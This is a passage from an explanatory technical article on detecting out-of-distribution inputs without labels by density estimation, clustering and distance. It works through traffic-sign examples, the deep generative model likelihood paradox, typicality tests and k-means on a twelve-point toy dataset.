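# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs without labels, by density, clusters and distance

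## What it means for an input to lie outside the training distribution

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. A model's test accuracy is measured on held-out examples of the same data, so it is a poor guide to how the model will perform on anything else. A detector runs beside the model and flags inputs that look unlike the training data, so that a person or a fallback routine can take over. One large family of detectors needs only the training inputs, not their labels. These detectors estimate where the training inputs are dense, sort them into clusters, or measure how far a new input lies from them.

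*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car built for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. Suppose the car's sign classifier has 43 possible outputs, the classes of the standard German dataset. For each image, it computes 43 numbers, converts them into proportions that add up to 1, and returns the class with the largest proportion. It has no output for signs outside these classes, so it assigns the Chinese sign to one of the German classes, possibly with a proportion close to 1, because training adjusted the network only to tell the 43 classes apart. The answer will sometimes be correct, but the classifier's test score was measured on German signs, so it gives no grounds for relying on that answer.

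*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a 41-class sign recogniser on Indian roads, running on a small in-car computer. The system labelled 75.33% of signs correctly in video of dense night traffic. It labelled only 37.05% correctly in a separate video, where some signs belonged to none of the 41 classes and others were familiar signs in unusual shapes or materials. The performance of the component that locates signs in the frame fell much less, so most of the loss came from the classifier, whose usual failure on unknown signs was to give a wrong label with high confidence. However, the 37.05% mixes unknown signs with odd-looking known ones, and the 75.33% may be too high because the training images came from the same recordings as the dense-traffic video.

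### The training distribution, and ways of leaving it

Researchers usually assume that training examples come independently from one probability distribution over inputs x and labels y, written P(x, y) and called the training distribution. Nobody observes this distribution directly, only the training set, which is a finite sample from it. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Because this definition depends only on where an input comes from, an OOD input can still lie in the middle of the training data.

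Of the many ways distributions can differ, the literature mostly deals with two, covariate shift and semantic shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines covariate shift as a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs, while P(y|x), the distribution of labels for a given input, stays fixed. Semantic shift occurs when inputs belong to classes that have no training label. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives examples of both for a driving system. Night-time is a covariate shift, because the kinds of object are the same but the lighting differs, and a bicycle is a semantic shift if the training data contained no bicycles.

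The Chinese sign can be either. A Chinese stop sign is a red octagon with a Chinese character on it, so the German label "stop" still fits. Other Chinese signs have no German label. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 classes for the German set and 127 for a Chinese one in its table of datasets, so even if every German class matched a Chinese one, 84 Chinese classes would have no German label.

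Covariate shift is, on average, the milder problem. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß, 2021) isolated it with synthetic sign images for 24 classes, in which only the pictogram changed from the German to the Austrian design while the background, blur and rain stayed identical. Classifiers trained on the German pictograms scored 98.85% on German test images and 82.03% on the current Austrian ones. A few classes caused most of the drop. Accuracy on the sign for trucks with trailers fell to 1.13%, although a German driver would presumably recognize the Austrian version easily.

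Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that most work targets only semantic shift, on the grounds that a good classifier should handle changes in style or lighting. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps decline any input that departs from its training data. A detector built from unlabelled inputs cannot tell the two kinds of shift apart, because it has only a sample from P(x) and, as Yang and colleagues point out, new classes change P(x) too.

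The terms "near" and "far" grade OOD inputs by difficulty. Near OOD inputs resemble the training data, as an unfamiliar warning triangle resembles familiar ones, while far OOD inputs plainly differ from it, as a photograph of a frog does. The hardest near cases share almost every feature with the training data. The two terms are loosely defined. *Visual Concept Networks* (Ganguly, 2024) explains the difference by similarity of meaning, but its example of a near case is the step from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits. Both datasets contain the digits 0 to 9, so they differ in appearance but not in meaning.

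### Rare is not the same as foreign

Some unusual inputs are not OOD. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a distribution of cats. A dog comes from a different distribution, while a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, comes from the same one but is improbable. The LaPerm is usually called an outlier, and by the definitions above an outlier is ID. For the European car, a genuine sign found at only a few junctions is an outlier, and the Chinese sign is OOD.

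Ruff and colleagues then drop this distinction, saying that the methods for finding dogs and LaPerms are essentially the same. This is reasonable, because a detector works from an input's position relative to the training data, and both animals lie where that data is sparse. Hodge and colleagues go further and count a sign with very few training images as OOD with respect to the model, since the model may never have learned it. That makes sense for a safety engineer, because the car may misread the sign whatever its origin. But it groups together two problems that need different remedies. A rare genuine sign calls for more pictures of it, while a sign from another country raises the question of whether the car should be driving there.

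### Three meanings of "unsupervised"

Writers call these detectors unsupervised, which can mean that the developers had no OOD examples to learn from, that the training data have no class labels, or that nobody has checked the training data, so they may already contain anomalies. Ruff and colleagues model this last case, called contamination, as a mixture, (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁺ is the distribution of normal data, P⁻ is the distribution of anomalies and η is the contamination rate. With η = 0.01, about one training example in a hundred is an unidentified anomaly.

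Training only on data presumed to be in-distribution (ID) goes by different names. *Near out-of-distribution detection for low-resolution radar micro-Doppler signatures* (2022) uses "unsupervised" for networks that learn only from samples presumed normal, and tests 1% contamination separately. Hodge and colleagues call training on ID data alone "semi-supervised", because a guarantee that every example is ID amounts to an implicit label. Ruff and colleagues reply, in effect, that such a guarantee is rarely reliable, because most of the data is probably normal but nobody is certain, and that the modelling problem is the same as in the unsupervised case.

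A detector can be unsupervised in that it needs no out-of-distribution (OOD) examples, no class labels, or no guarantee that its training data is free of anomalies. Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier on a collection of OOD examples, is not unsupervised in any of these ways. A very common baseline flags inputs for which the classifier's highest class probability is low. It needs no OOD examples, but its classifier needs class labels. The Mahalanobis distance (distance from a mean, rescaled by the spread and correlation of the data) also needs class labels when each class has its own mean. Density estimates, the distance to the nearest training examples, and the Mahalanobis distance from a single overall mean need neither OOD examples nor class labels. They also run on training data that contains anomalies, but they treat those anomalies as normal and become less likely to flag similar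 inputs. Methods that look for very small clusters instead assume that the training data may contain foreign points, and try to find them.

Computing a distance requires no labels, but engineers often compute it on the internal representation of a network trained with labels, so only the detector's last step is label-free.

### From an input to an alarm

Nearly all these detectors represent the input as a list of numbers, compute an OOD score from the list, and flag the input if its score exceeds a threshold. The score is higher for inputs less like the training data. Much of the literature reverses the scale, so that a high score means ID, as in the formula that *ImageNet-OOD* gives. The choice of direction makes no substantive difference, but readers need to check which one each paper uses.

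Whether an input lies far from the training data depends on how the input is represented. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and measuring distances between images directly on those numbers often gives poor results. Ruff and colleagues observe that a dog whose fur has the colour and texture of some cat's can be closer to that cat, pixel by pixel, than two breeds of cat are to each other. A neural network transforms the pixels through a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers. The list from a late layer is called the image's feature vector, or embedding. In a network that has learned its task well, images that are similar in ways relevant to the task tend to have feature vectors that lie close together, even if their backgrounds differ. Most modern detectors of this family therefore score feature vectors rather than pixels.

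Hodge and colleagues describe the scoring step of unsupervised detection in terms of clusters. A function sorts N unlabelled training inputs into K clusters, and a cluster is OOD if it contains "at most a few data points". They add that such algorithms are explainable, which counts in their favour as evidence in a safety case. The rule does not specify how many points count as a few or how to choose K, and the choice of K can determine the result. If K equals N, every point is its own cluster and therefore OOD, while if K equals 1, no point is ever OOD. The rule also covers only training points, so applying it to a new input requires a way to assign that input to a cluster.

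That last gap separates two jobs. Auditing looks for members of a fixed dataset that do not belong, while screening checks whether a new input belongs with the data already collected. Yang and colleagues reserve the name "outlier detection" for auditing, where the detector has every observation from the start, and note that the other tasks learn from one set of data and judge another. The small-cluster rule, in its original form, is a rule for auditing. Density and distance work for both jobs, though an audit must not count a point as its own nearest neighbour. A data curator can spend an afternoon reviewing an audit's alarms, whereas a car has to react to a screening alarm at once. If an audit misses a batch of foreign signs, similar signs on the road will then look familiar during screening.

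### Scoring the detector

To compare detectors, researchers collect test inputs of known origin and check how well the scores separate in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones. Suppose a detector gives four German signs the scores 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three Chinese signs the scores 4, 7 and 9.

The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, and calculating it requires no threshold. The four German signs and three Chinese signs form 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The Chinese sign at 4 scores higher than three of the German signs, and those at 7 and 9 score higher than all four, so the Chinese sign scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, or about 92%. A detector that assigned scores at random would get 50% on average.

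FPR95 does involve one. Set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and count the share of OOD inputs it accepts as well. With only four German signs, accepting at least 95% means accepting them all, so the threshold is 6. The Chinese sign at 4 gets through, and FPR95 is one in three, or 33%; lower is better. (The name stands for "false positive rate". By convention ID is the positive class, so an OOD input that gets through is a false positive.)

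If the highest German score were 8 instead of 6, perhaps because that sign is rare, AUROC would drop from 92% to 83%. FPR95 would double to 67%, because the threshold would have to rise to 8 and the Chinese sign that scores 7 would fall below it. A few ID outliers can raise FPR95 more than they lower AUROC, so a detector may do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

Both figures also depend on which OOD inputs the researchers chose. *A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance* (2023) tested several standard scores on German traffic signs, using features from a network that had learned to compress and rebuild the images without labels. Scoring by the distance to the nearest training examples gave an AUROC of 97% against handwritten digits, 86% against photographs of animals and vehicles, and 61% against outliers made from noise. The Mahalanobis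 distance gave 98%, 62% and 71%, respectively. Neither score separated noise well, even though noise looks very different from a traffic sign. The paper was promoting a rival method, so its results may understate how well these two scores can perform, but that alone probably doesn't explain why they vary so much between types of OOD input.

### Twelve training points

These methods can give different results even on a much smaller dataset, with only twelve training inputs that are each a single number.

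| Group | Training values |
|---|---|
| Loose group | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Tight group | 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 10.4 |
| Pair | 20.0, 20.2 |

Three new inputs arrive: 5.5, 11.0 and 20.1.

Distance to the nearest training value does not by itself settle which of the three inputs a detector should flag. The input 5.5 has the largest distance, 1.5, but members of the loose group are themselves a full unit apart. The input 11.0 is only 0.6 from its nearest training value, which is still six times the spacing inside the tight group. The input 20.1 is the closest to the data, with a training value 0.1 away on either side, but those are the only two of the twelve training values in that area, and we cannot tell from the list whether they are rare but genuine readings or faults that nobody removed.

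## Density: when a low probability marks an input as foreign

A density-based detector flags inputs where the density is low. Density is probability per unit of volume or, for inputs that are single numbers, per unit of length. If the density p(x) is 0.05 around x = 3, about 0.5% of inputs fall in an interval of length 0.1 there. The usual OOD score is −log p(x), which rises as the density falls. Every such detector has to estimate the density, and for the twelve training values, which of the new inputs 5.5, 11.0 and 20.1 gets the highest score depends on which standard estimate it uses.

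### Three ways to estimate a density

The simplest estimate treats the data as one bell-shaped cloud, a Gaussian. To fit it, compute the mean μ of the training inputs and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For inputs with d features, the density is

p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. Only the exponent depends on x, and it contains the squared Mahalanobis distance from x to μ, so this detector ranks inputs exactly as that distance does. For the twelve values, μ is 8.43 and the standard deviation is 6.49. The density therefore peaks at 8.43, which is more than 1.5 units from any training value, and an input there gets a lower OOD score than any of the real data.

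A Gaussian mixture adds up several bells: p(x) = Σₖ wₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ), where N is the formula above and the weights wₖ sum to 1. No formula gives the best fit directly, because we do not know which bell each input belongs to. The expectation-maximisation algorithm (EM) starts from a guess and alternates two steps. In the expectation step, it computes what share of the density at each training input xᵢ comes from each bell:

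rᵢₖ = wₖ N(xᵢ; μₖ, Σₖ) / Σⱼ wⱼ N(xᵢ; μⱼ, Σⱼ)

In the maximisation step, the algorithm refits each bell k to all the inputs, weighting input i by rᵢₖ. The new wₖ is the average of rᵢₖ over the inputs, and the new mean and covariance are averages weighted by rᵢₖ. The likelihood of the training data, which is the product of their densities, never falls from one round to the next, and the algorithm stops when the likelihood barely rises.

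If three bells start near the three groups of training values, EM converges to means of 2, 10.2 and 20.1, standard deviations of 1.41, 0.14 and 0.10, and weights of 5/12, 5/12 and 2/12. A different number of bells or a different starting guess can give a different answer. The fit can also fail if a bell shrinks onto a single training value, because its density there grows without limit. Software usually prevents this by enforcing a minimum variance.

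Kernel density estimation skips the fitting. It centres a small bell on every one of the N training values and averages them:

p(x) = (1/(N·h)) Σᵢ φ((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here φ is the standard Gaussian bell curve, with height 0.399 at its centre, and h is the bandwidth, which sets the width of each curve. With d features, h^d replaces h in the first factor, and the amount of data needed for a usable estimate grows very fast with d. For the input 5.5 and a bandwidth of 1, the training value 4 is 1.5 away and contributes φ(1.5) = 0.130, the value 3 contributes 0.018, and the other ten together contribute less than 0.001. The sum is 0.148, and dividing by 12 gives a density of about 0.012.

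| Estimate | Density at 5.5 | Density at 11.0 | Density at 20.1 | Strangest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.012 | 20.1 |
| Mixture of three Gaussians | 0.0055 | 0.00000013 | 0.66 | 11.0 |
| Kernel, bandwidth 1 | 0.012 | 0.12 | 0.066 | 5.5 |
| Kernel, bandwidth 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.40 | 5.5 |

Each of the three estimates ranks a different input as the strangest. Under the single Gaussian, the density is lowest at 20.1 because it is far from the overall mean. Under the mixture, it is lowest at 11.0, which is more than five standard deviations from the tight group, while 5.5 is only two and a half from the loose one. Under the kernel estimate, it is lowest at 5.5 because the estimate uses the same width everywhere and so ignores how spread out each group is.

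Bandwidth matters as much as the choice of method. At a bandwidth of 0.1, even the input 2.5, halfway between two members of the loose group, has a density of only about 0.0000025, so a detector with a threshold suited to the tight group would flag it. A standard check is to leave out each training value in turn and compute its density from the others. This check rules out 0.1, because every member of the loose group then gets a density of around 10⁻²². It favours a bandwidth near 1, but at that width 11.0 looks ordinary even though it lies well outside the tight group, so no single bandwidth suits both groups.

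### From low density to "out of distribution"

Suppose the estimate is a good one. To conclude that a low-density input is OOD, we still need some premises:

1. The estimated density is close to the true one, including in places where there are few or no training data.
2. Inputs from the training distribution rarely land where the density is low.
3. Inputs from other distributions usually do.

If all three hold, an input with low density is more likely to be OOD than an input with high density.

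The claim about ID inputs is the safest, because the engineer can make it true by choosing the threshold. If the engineer sets it so that 95% of held-out ID inputs pass, about 5% of future ones will fail. But rules that don't flag low density can achieve the same rate. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many regions hold 95% of a distribution. For a standard Gaussian, a detector could reject both tails, only the right tail, or a thin slice through the middle, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. The density rule accepts the region with the smallest volume. That is sensible if foreign inputs are spread evenly over the whole space, but the training data contain no information about where foreign inputs fall.

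### The likelihood paradox

For images, the claim that foreign inputs have low density turned out to be badly wrong. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested it with Glow, a neural network that estimates the density of images. Glow is a normalizing flow, which means that it transforms an image x, by reversible steps, into a list of numbers z = f(x) of the same length. Training adjusts f so that the lists behave like draws from a standard Gaussian. The density of the image is then

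log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x.

They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and computed the density of images from SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google Street View. They repeated the experiment with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They measured density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

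| Glow trained on | Its training images | New images from the same set | Images from the foreign set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

In both cases, the foreign images had higher density than the images Glow was trained on. The gap of 1.075 bits is per pixel value, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the full gap is about 3,300 bits. The density of an average house-number image is therefore higher by a factor of roughly 2 to the power 3,300. A detector that flagged low densities would reject the photographs and accept the house numbers.

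The whole range of SVHN densities was shifted upwards, so a few odd images did not cause this. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect with two other kinds of model, a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses images and rebuilds them. It also appeared when they trained Glow on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, and stopping the training early did not prevent it. However, the effect goes in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 photographs.

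The gap for house numbers in general is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that the official SVHN test images are simpler than the training images, so some generative models assign higher likelihood to the test images than to the images they were trained on. This difference would not explain the result for clothes and digits, which involves no SVHN images.

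Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term, because log p(z) alone was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be for foreign inputs. But when they rebuilt Glow so that the volume term was the same for every image, house numbers still got the higher density. They attribute this simpler model's result to house numbers varying less than photographs and sitting near the middle of the same range. In a one-dimensional Gaussian model with mean 0 and variance 1, for example, log p(x) equals a constant minus x²/2. If foreign data also have mean 0 but variance s², their average log density is the same constant minus s²/2, which rises as s² shrinks. With s² = 0.5, the gain over the training data is only 0.25 per dimension, but over 3,072 independent dimensions it adds up to 768, or a density ratio of e⁷⁶⁸. Smooth, low-contrast images can therefore get a higher density than the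 training images without resembling any of them.

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, object that this explanation looks at each dimension separately. For example, a ball in the hole of a ring has the same mean as the ring and a smaller variance, yet the two shapes do not overlap. They found that a flat plane completely separates the clothes from the digits, and that a very small neural network given 30 numbers per image distinguished CIFAR-10 from SVHN with more than 95% accuracy on each set. They think a flexible enough model should be able to give the foreign images low density, and that the failure lies mainly in how the models are built and trained.

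In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) blame Glow's use of a single Gaussian to represent its training data. Many datasets consist of separate clusters, such as trousers and shoes. A reversible, continuous map cannot split one connected region into two, so some density remains between the clusters. When they replaced the single Gaussian with two separate bell-shaped distributions and trained Glow on trousers and sneakers only, the average negative log-likelihood of handwritten digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680, which means a much lower density. But the digits still had high density under a single-Gaussian model trained on trousers alone, which form only one cluster, so the mismatch is probably one cause of the paradox but not the only one.

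### Density changes with the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even the true density is not a reliable guide, in which case a better model would not remove the paradox. An object's density depends on how we describe it. Imagine square signs with sides spread evenly between 1 and 3 units. Every sign has a density of 0.5 when measured by side length, but when measured by area, the density falls from 0.25 for the smallest signs to 0.083 for the largest. A density-based detector that used area would therefore flag the largest signs first, even though area and side length can each be computed from the other.

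If an invertible function f turns x into z, then the density of z is the density of x divided by |det ∂f/∂x|, the factor by which f stretches space at that point. Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, applying such a function should not change a detector's result, because it loses no information about the input. They then show that density completely violates this principle.

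- For almost any distribution, some invertible change of coordinates makes the density the same everywhere. In one dimension, it is enough to replace each value by the share of the data below it. A density-based detector then has nothing to rank.
- Another change of coordinates gives every input whatever density we like, as long as the chosen densities are continuous and stay above some positive minimum. It needs to alter only one of the input's features.
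- In two or more dimensions, we can choose any two inputs and find a change of coordinates that swaps their densities while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was.

The last result matters most for designs like Glow, because even if the transformed data follow a perfect standard Gaussian, a particular input's position within it may be arbitrary. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an example of the same problem. The ordinary and anomalous data both follow simple two-dimensional Gaussians, but after a change of coordinates, a search for low density fails to find the anomalies.

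These proofs use transformations designed to defeat a detector, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that engineers rarely transform features for that purpose. But they argue that nobody chose the usual features with density in mind either. The pixel values of a photograph depend on the camera sensor, the contrast settings and the method used to shrink the image, each of which stretches some parts of the space of images and squeezes others. A detector built on pixels therefore relies on the untested assumption that these choices suit it.

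### High density is not high probability

The probability of landing in a region is its density multiplied by its volume, so a dense region can be very improbable if it is small. In the mixture for the twelve values, the density is 0.66 at 20.1, in the middle of the pair, and only 0.12 at 2, in the middle of the loose group. But the loose group holds five of the twelve training values, while the pair holds only two.

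Le Lan and Dinh give a starker example with coloured pixels. Most of the pixels are near-black and spread over a fairly large range of shades. About one in a thousand is white, and the white pixels are packed into a range a thousand times smaller, so the two groups have equal density. The white pixels are obvious anomalies to the eye, but a detector that uses the true density flags only a few dark grey pixels that are almost indistinguishable from the black ones.

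In high dimensions, samples can be rare where the density is highest. A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, around e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at a typical draw. But there is so little volume near the origin that almost every draw lies between 53 and 58 units away, close to √3072 ≈ 55.4. An input at the origin would be unlike anything in the training data, but a density-based detector would give it the best possible score.

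This suggests looking for the typical set, the region where draws from the distribution actually fall. The average of −log p(x) over the distribution is its entropy H. An input is typical if its own −log p(x) is close to H, so the typicality score is |−log p(x) − H|, and the detector flags inputs whose density is too high or too low. It would therefore flag house numbers that are far denser than the photographs. But the score still depends on p(x), so the change-of-coordinates argument applies to it too, and if the density is the same everywhere, every input gets a score of zero.

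### What p(x) leaves out

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a more general objection. What the engineer wants to know is the probability that an input is OOD. Suppose that a share π of all incoming inputs are OOD, and that these have density q(x). Bayes' rule gives

P(OOD | x) = π·q(x) / (π·q(x) + (1 − π)·p(x))

For a fixed π, this depends only on the ratio q(x)/p(x). Changing coordinates does not change the ratio, because it divides both densities by the same factor. Ranking inputs by p(x) alone amounts to assuming that q(x) is constant.

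In a one-dimensional example, ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The ID density is the same at −2 and 2, so a density-based detector gives both inputs the same score. But the OOD density is about seven times the ID density at 2, and only about 1/400 of it at −2. The ratio of OOD density to ID density, q(x)/p(x), is e^(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the best possible detector flags large values.

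Suppose an engineer models the ID data with a Gaussian of variance 1 and can choose its mean. The true mean, 0, fits best and gives an AUROC of about 85.5%. A mean far to the left describes the data very badly, but the model's density then falls steadily with x across all the inputs that occur, and the AUROC rises to 92.1%, the best achievable. The engineer would need to know that the OOD inputs lie on the right, because if they lay on the left, the same model would tend to give them higher densities than the ID inputs.

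Li and colleagues found the same tension in realistic models. They took the feature vectors that a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, computes for ImageNet photographs, and fitted a Gaussian mixture with one Gaussian per class. Then they gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all features as uncorrelated and equally variable. As they did so, the fit to the ID data steadily worsened, but the AUROC against photographs of classes outside ImageNet steadily rose. This mixture relies on class labels, but the result still counts against the idea that a more accurate density must detect more OOD inputs.

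They also trained normalizing flows of various sizes on celebrity faces and tested them against CIFAR-10. The models with the worst fit detected poorly, but past a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC. The problem also affects newer image generators. A Diffusion Transformer, which learns to remove noise from images, was trained on ImageNet, and its training loss was used to score inputs. It detected photographs of plants and animals from another collection fairly well but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures. It could often restore noisy texture images accurately without having trained on them, so its loss on them stayed low.

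An accurate density can still mark the wrong inputs as foreign if it reflects differences that are irrelevant to the task. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half of the animals are dogs, an accurate model of breed frequencies makes each dog breed 100 times less probable than each cat breed, so every dog looks more foreign than any cat. This difference is irrelevant to someone who wants to detect other species, and a model of only the frequencies of "dog" and "cat" would serve them better. But deciding which details to ignore requires some idea of what the detector should catch.

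### Repairs and what they cost

Since the ratio q(x)/p(x) is the right quantity, one fix is to use a stand-in for q(x). The likelihood-ratio method trains a second generative model on copies of the training images with some pixels replaced at random. The copies lose much of their content but keep general properties such as large smooth areas. The OOD score is the second model's log density minus the first model's. A smooth image has high density under both models, so the effect of smoothness largely cancels out, and what remains should reflect the content.

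Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) tested how stable this is in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*. They trained VAEs on CIFAR-10, used celebrity faces as the OOD inputs, and made the faces darker or brighter. With random pixel replacement, the AUROC was 1% for faces at a fifth of their normal brightness, 33% at normal brightness and 87% at 1.8 times normal. When the copies were blurred instead, the AUROCs at the same brightness levels were 94%, 46% and 0.4%. The choice of stand-in therefore determined which faces the detector caught, as Bayes' rule would lead us to expect if the stand-in is a poor match for the real OOD inputs. Choi and colleagues proposed their own score, based on how much the model's parameters would have to change to accommodate the new input. Its AUROC stayed between 77% and 98% over the same range of brightness. Their choice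 of test may favour their score, but that is unlikely to explain a swing from 1% to 87% on the same faces.

Another correction adjusts for image complexity directly. The detector compresses the image with a lossless program, such as one that writes PNG files, and subtracts the compressed length in bits, L(x), from −log₂ p(x). The score is therefore −log₂ p(x) − L(x). The detector subtracts less for a simple image than for a complicated photograph, which is harder to compress. This method needs no second trained model, but the compressor still serves as q(x), and its design reflects a particular guess about what makes images simple. According to Choi and colleagues, the correction performs poorly with VAEs.

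Typicality tests don't require a specified alternative, and they work best on groups of inputs. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2024) explain why in *Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning*. The test compares a statistic, such as the log-likelihood, with its usual value in training. This statistic can vary widely between individual ID inputs, so a large deviation may mean only that an input is an unusual member of the training distribution. Averaging over many inputs from the same source removes most of this variation. A batch of a hundred house numbers may therefore be easy to recognise as foreign even if each one is hard to recognise alone, but batching doesn't help a car that encounters a single strange sign.

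Keshtmand and colleagues group each test input with its nearest neighbours among the other test inputs. With groups of ten and features learned using class labels, their method reached an AUROC of 90% when the training data were CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and the foreign inputs were house numbers. Scoring by nearest-neighbour distance on the same features gave 83%. When they trained on Caltech-256, another photograph collection, their method's AUROC was within two percentage points of chance on four of the five foreign datasets.

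Another difficulty is that whether an input counts as typical depends on the statistic used, and the data don't determine which statistic to use. Li and colleagues return to the high-dimensional Gaussian, where an input at the origin is highly atypical in its distance from the origin but perfectly typical in the average of its coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly every draw.

A much simpler model can avoid the paradox on the datasets that made it famous. Just and Ghosal fitted a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to the raw CIFAR-10 pixels, and it separated photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 100%. The same method scored 86.5% on clothes against digits, while the most flexible flow they tried, which also had the highest likelihood on clothes, scored 50%. Just and Ghosal suspect that the paradox comes partly from convolutional layers, which process images in small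 overlapping patches. Glow has these layers and the Gaussian does not. The Gaussian also models how every pixel varies with every other pixel, and house numbers presumably break some of the fine patterns that hold across nearly all of the photographs.

Reducing the images first also helped the flexible models. When Just and Ghosal described each picture of clothing by its 100 main directions of variation instead of 784 pixel values, the Gaussian-type model rose to 95.8%, and the flow that had been at chance rose to 99.1%. But they used 100 directions for clothes and 2,500 for CIFAR-10, and someone without any OOD images couldn't test which number works best. Both of their tests also pair datasets that a person can tell apart at a glance. The tests show that a plain Gaussian is worth trying before a deep generative model, but they don't show that it would detect an unfamiliar warning triangle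 among familiar ones.

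## Clusters: when a small group, or no group, marks an input as foreign

A clustering algorithm sorts inputs into groups whose members resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. A mixture of Gaussians does this too, but uses the groups only to compute a density. Clustering detectors judge an input by which group it belongs to, if any. A person looking at the twelve training values would see a loose group, a tight group and a stray pair, and would probably judge a new value the same way.

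In their survey *Anomaly Detection*, Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) find three different assumptions behind such detectors:

- Anomalies belong to no cluster.
- Anomalies lie far from the centre of their nearest cluster.
- Anomalies form small or sparse clusters, while normal inputs form large, dense ones.

These assumptions can conflict. Suppose a faulty sensor sends the same wrong reading thirty times. The readings form a cluster and lie exactly at its centre, so a detector that relies on either of the first two assumptions accepts them. Chandola and colleagues explain that researchers introduced the small-cluster assumption to handle such cases. But some algorithms assign every input to a cluster, so a single extreme reading may end up in a large one, and a detector that uses only cluster size will then accept it.

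### k-means and the choice of K

The k-means algorithm needs the number of clusters, K, in advance. It starts with K guessed centres, then repeatedly assigns each training value to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its assigned values. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the values and their centres, so the assignments eventually stop changing and the algorithm stops. It works much like EM, except that each value belongs wholly to one cluster.

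With K = 3 and starting centres near the three groups, k-means finds clusters of 5, 5 and 2 members, centred at 2, 10.2 and 20.1. To screen a new input, the detector assigns it to the cluster with the nearest centre.

| New input | Distance from its centre | Members of its cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 11.0 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 20.1 | 0 | 2 |

Scoring by distance makes 5.5 the most anomalous input and gives 20.1 the most normal score possible, while a detector that uses cluster size would flag only 20.1. The clusters are the same in both cases, so the results differ only because of the assumption about anomalies.

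Distance from the centre doesn't account for how spread out a cluster is. The input 11.0 is only 0.8 from its centre, but every member of the tight group is within 0.2 of that centre. Dividing each distance by the cluster's standard deviation corrects this and makes 11.0 the strangest input, as it is under the Gaussian mixture. A rule based on cluster size ignores distance, so even an input of −1,000 would pass. It would join the loose group, which has the nearest centre, and that group's five members are enough for it to pass.

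The results also depend on K. With K = 2, merging the pair with the tight group gives the lowest total squared distance. The clusters then have five and seven members, so the size rule no longer flags 20.1. The distance rule now flags it, because the merged cluster's centre is at 13.0, 7.1 away. With K = 4, k-means splits the loose group into clusters of three and two, so a rule that flags clusters of two would flag part of the loose group as well as the pair.

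| K | Cluster sizes | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 504.9 |
| 2 | 5, 7 | 150.1 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 2 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 5, 2 | 2.6 |
| 12 | twelve clusters of 1 | 0 |

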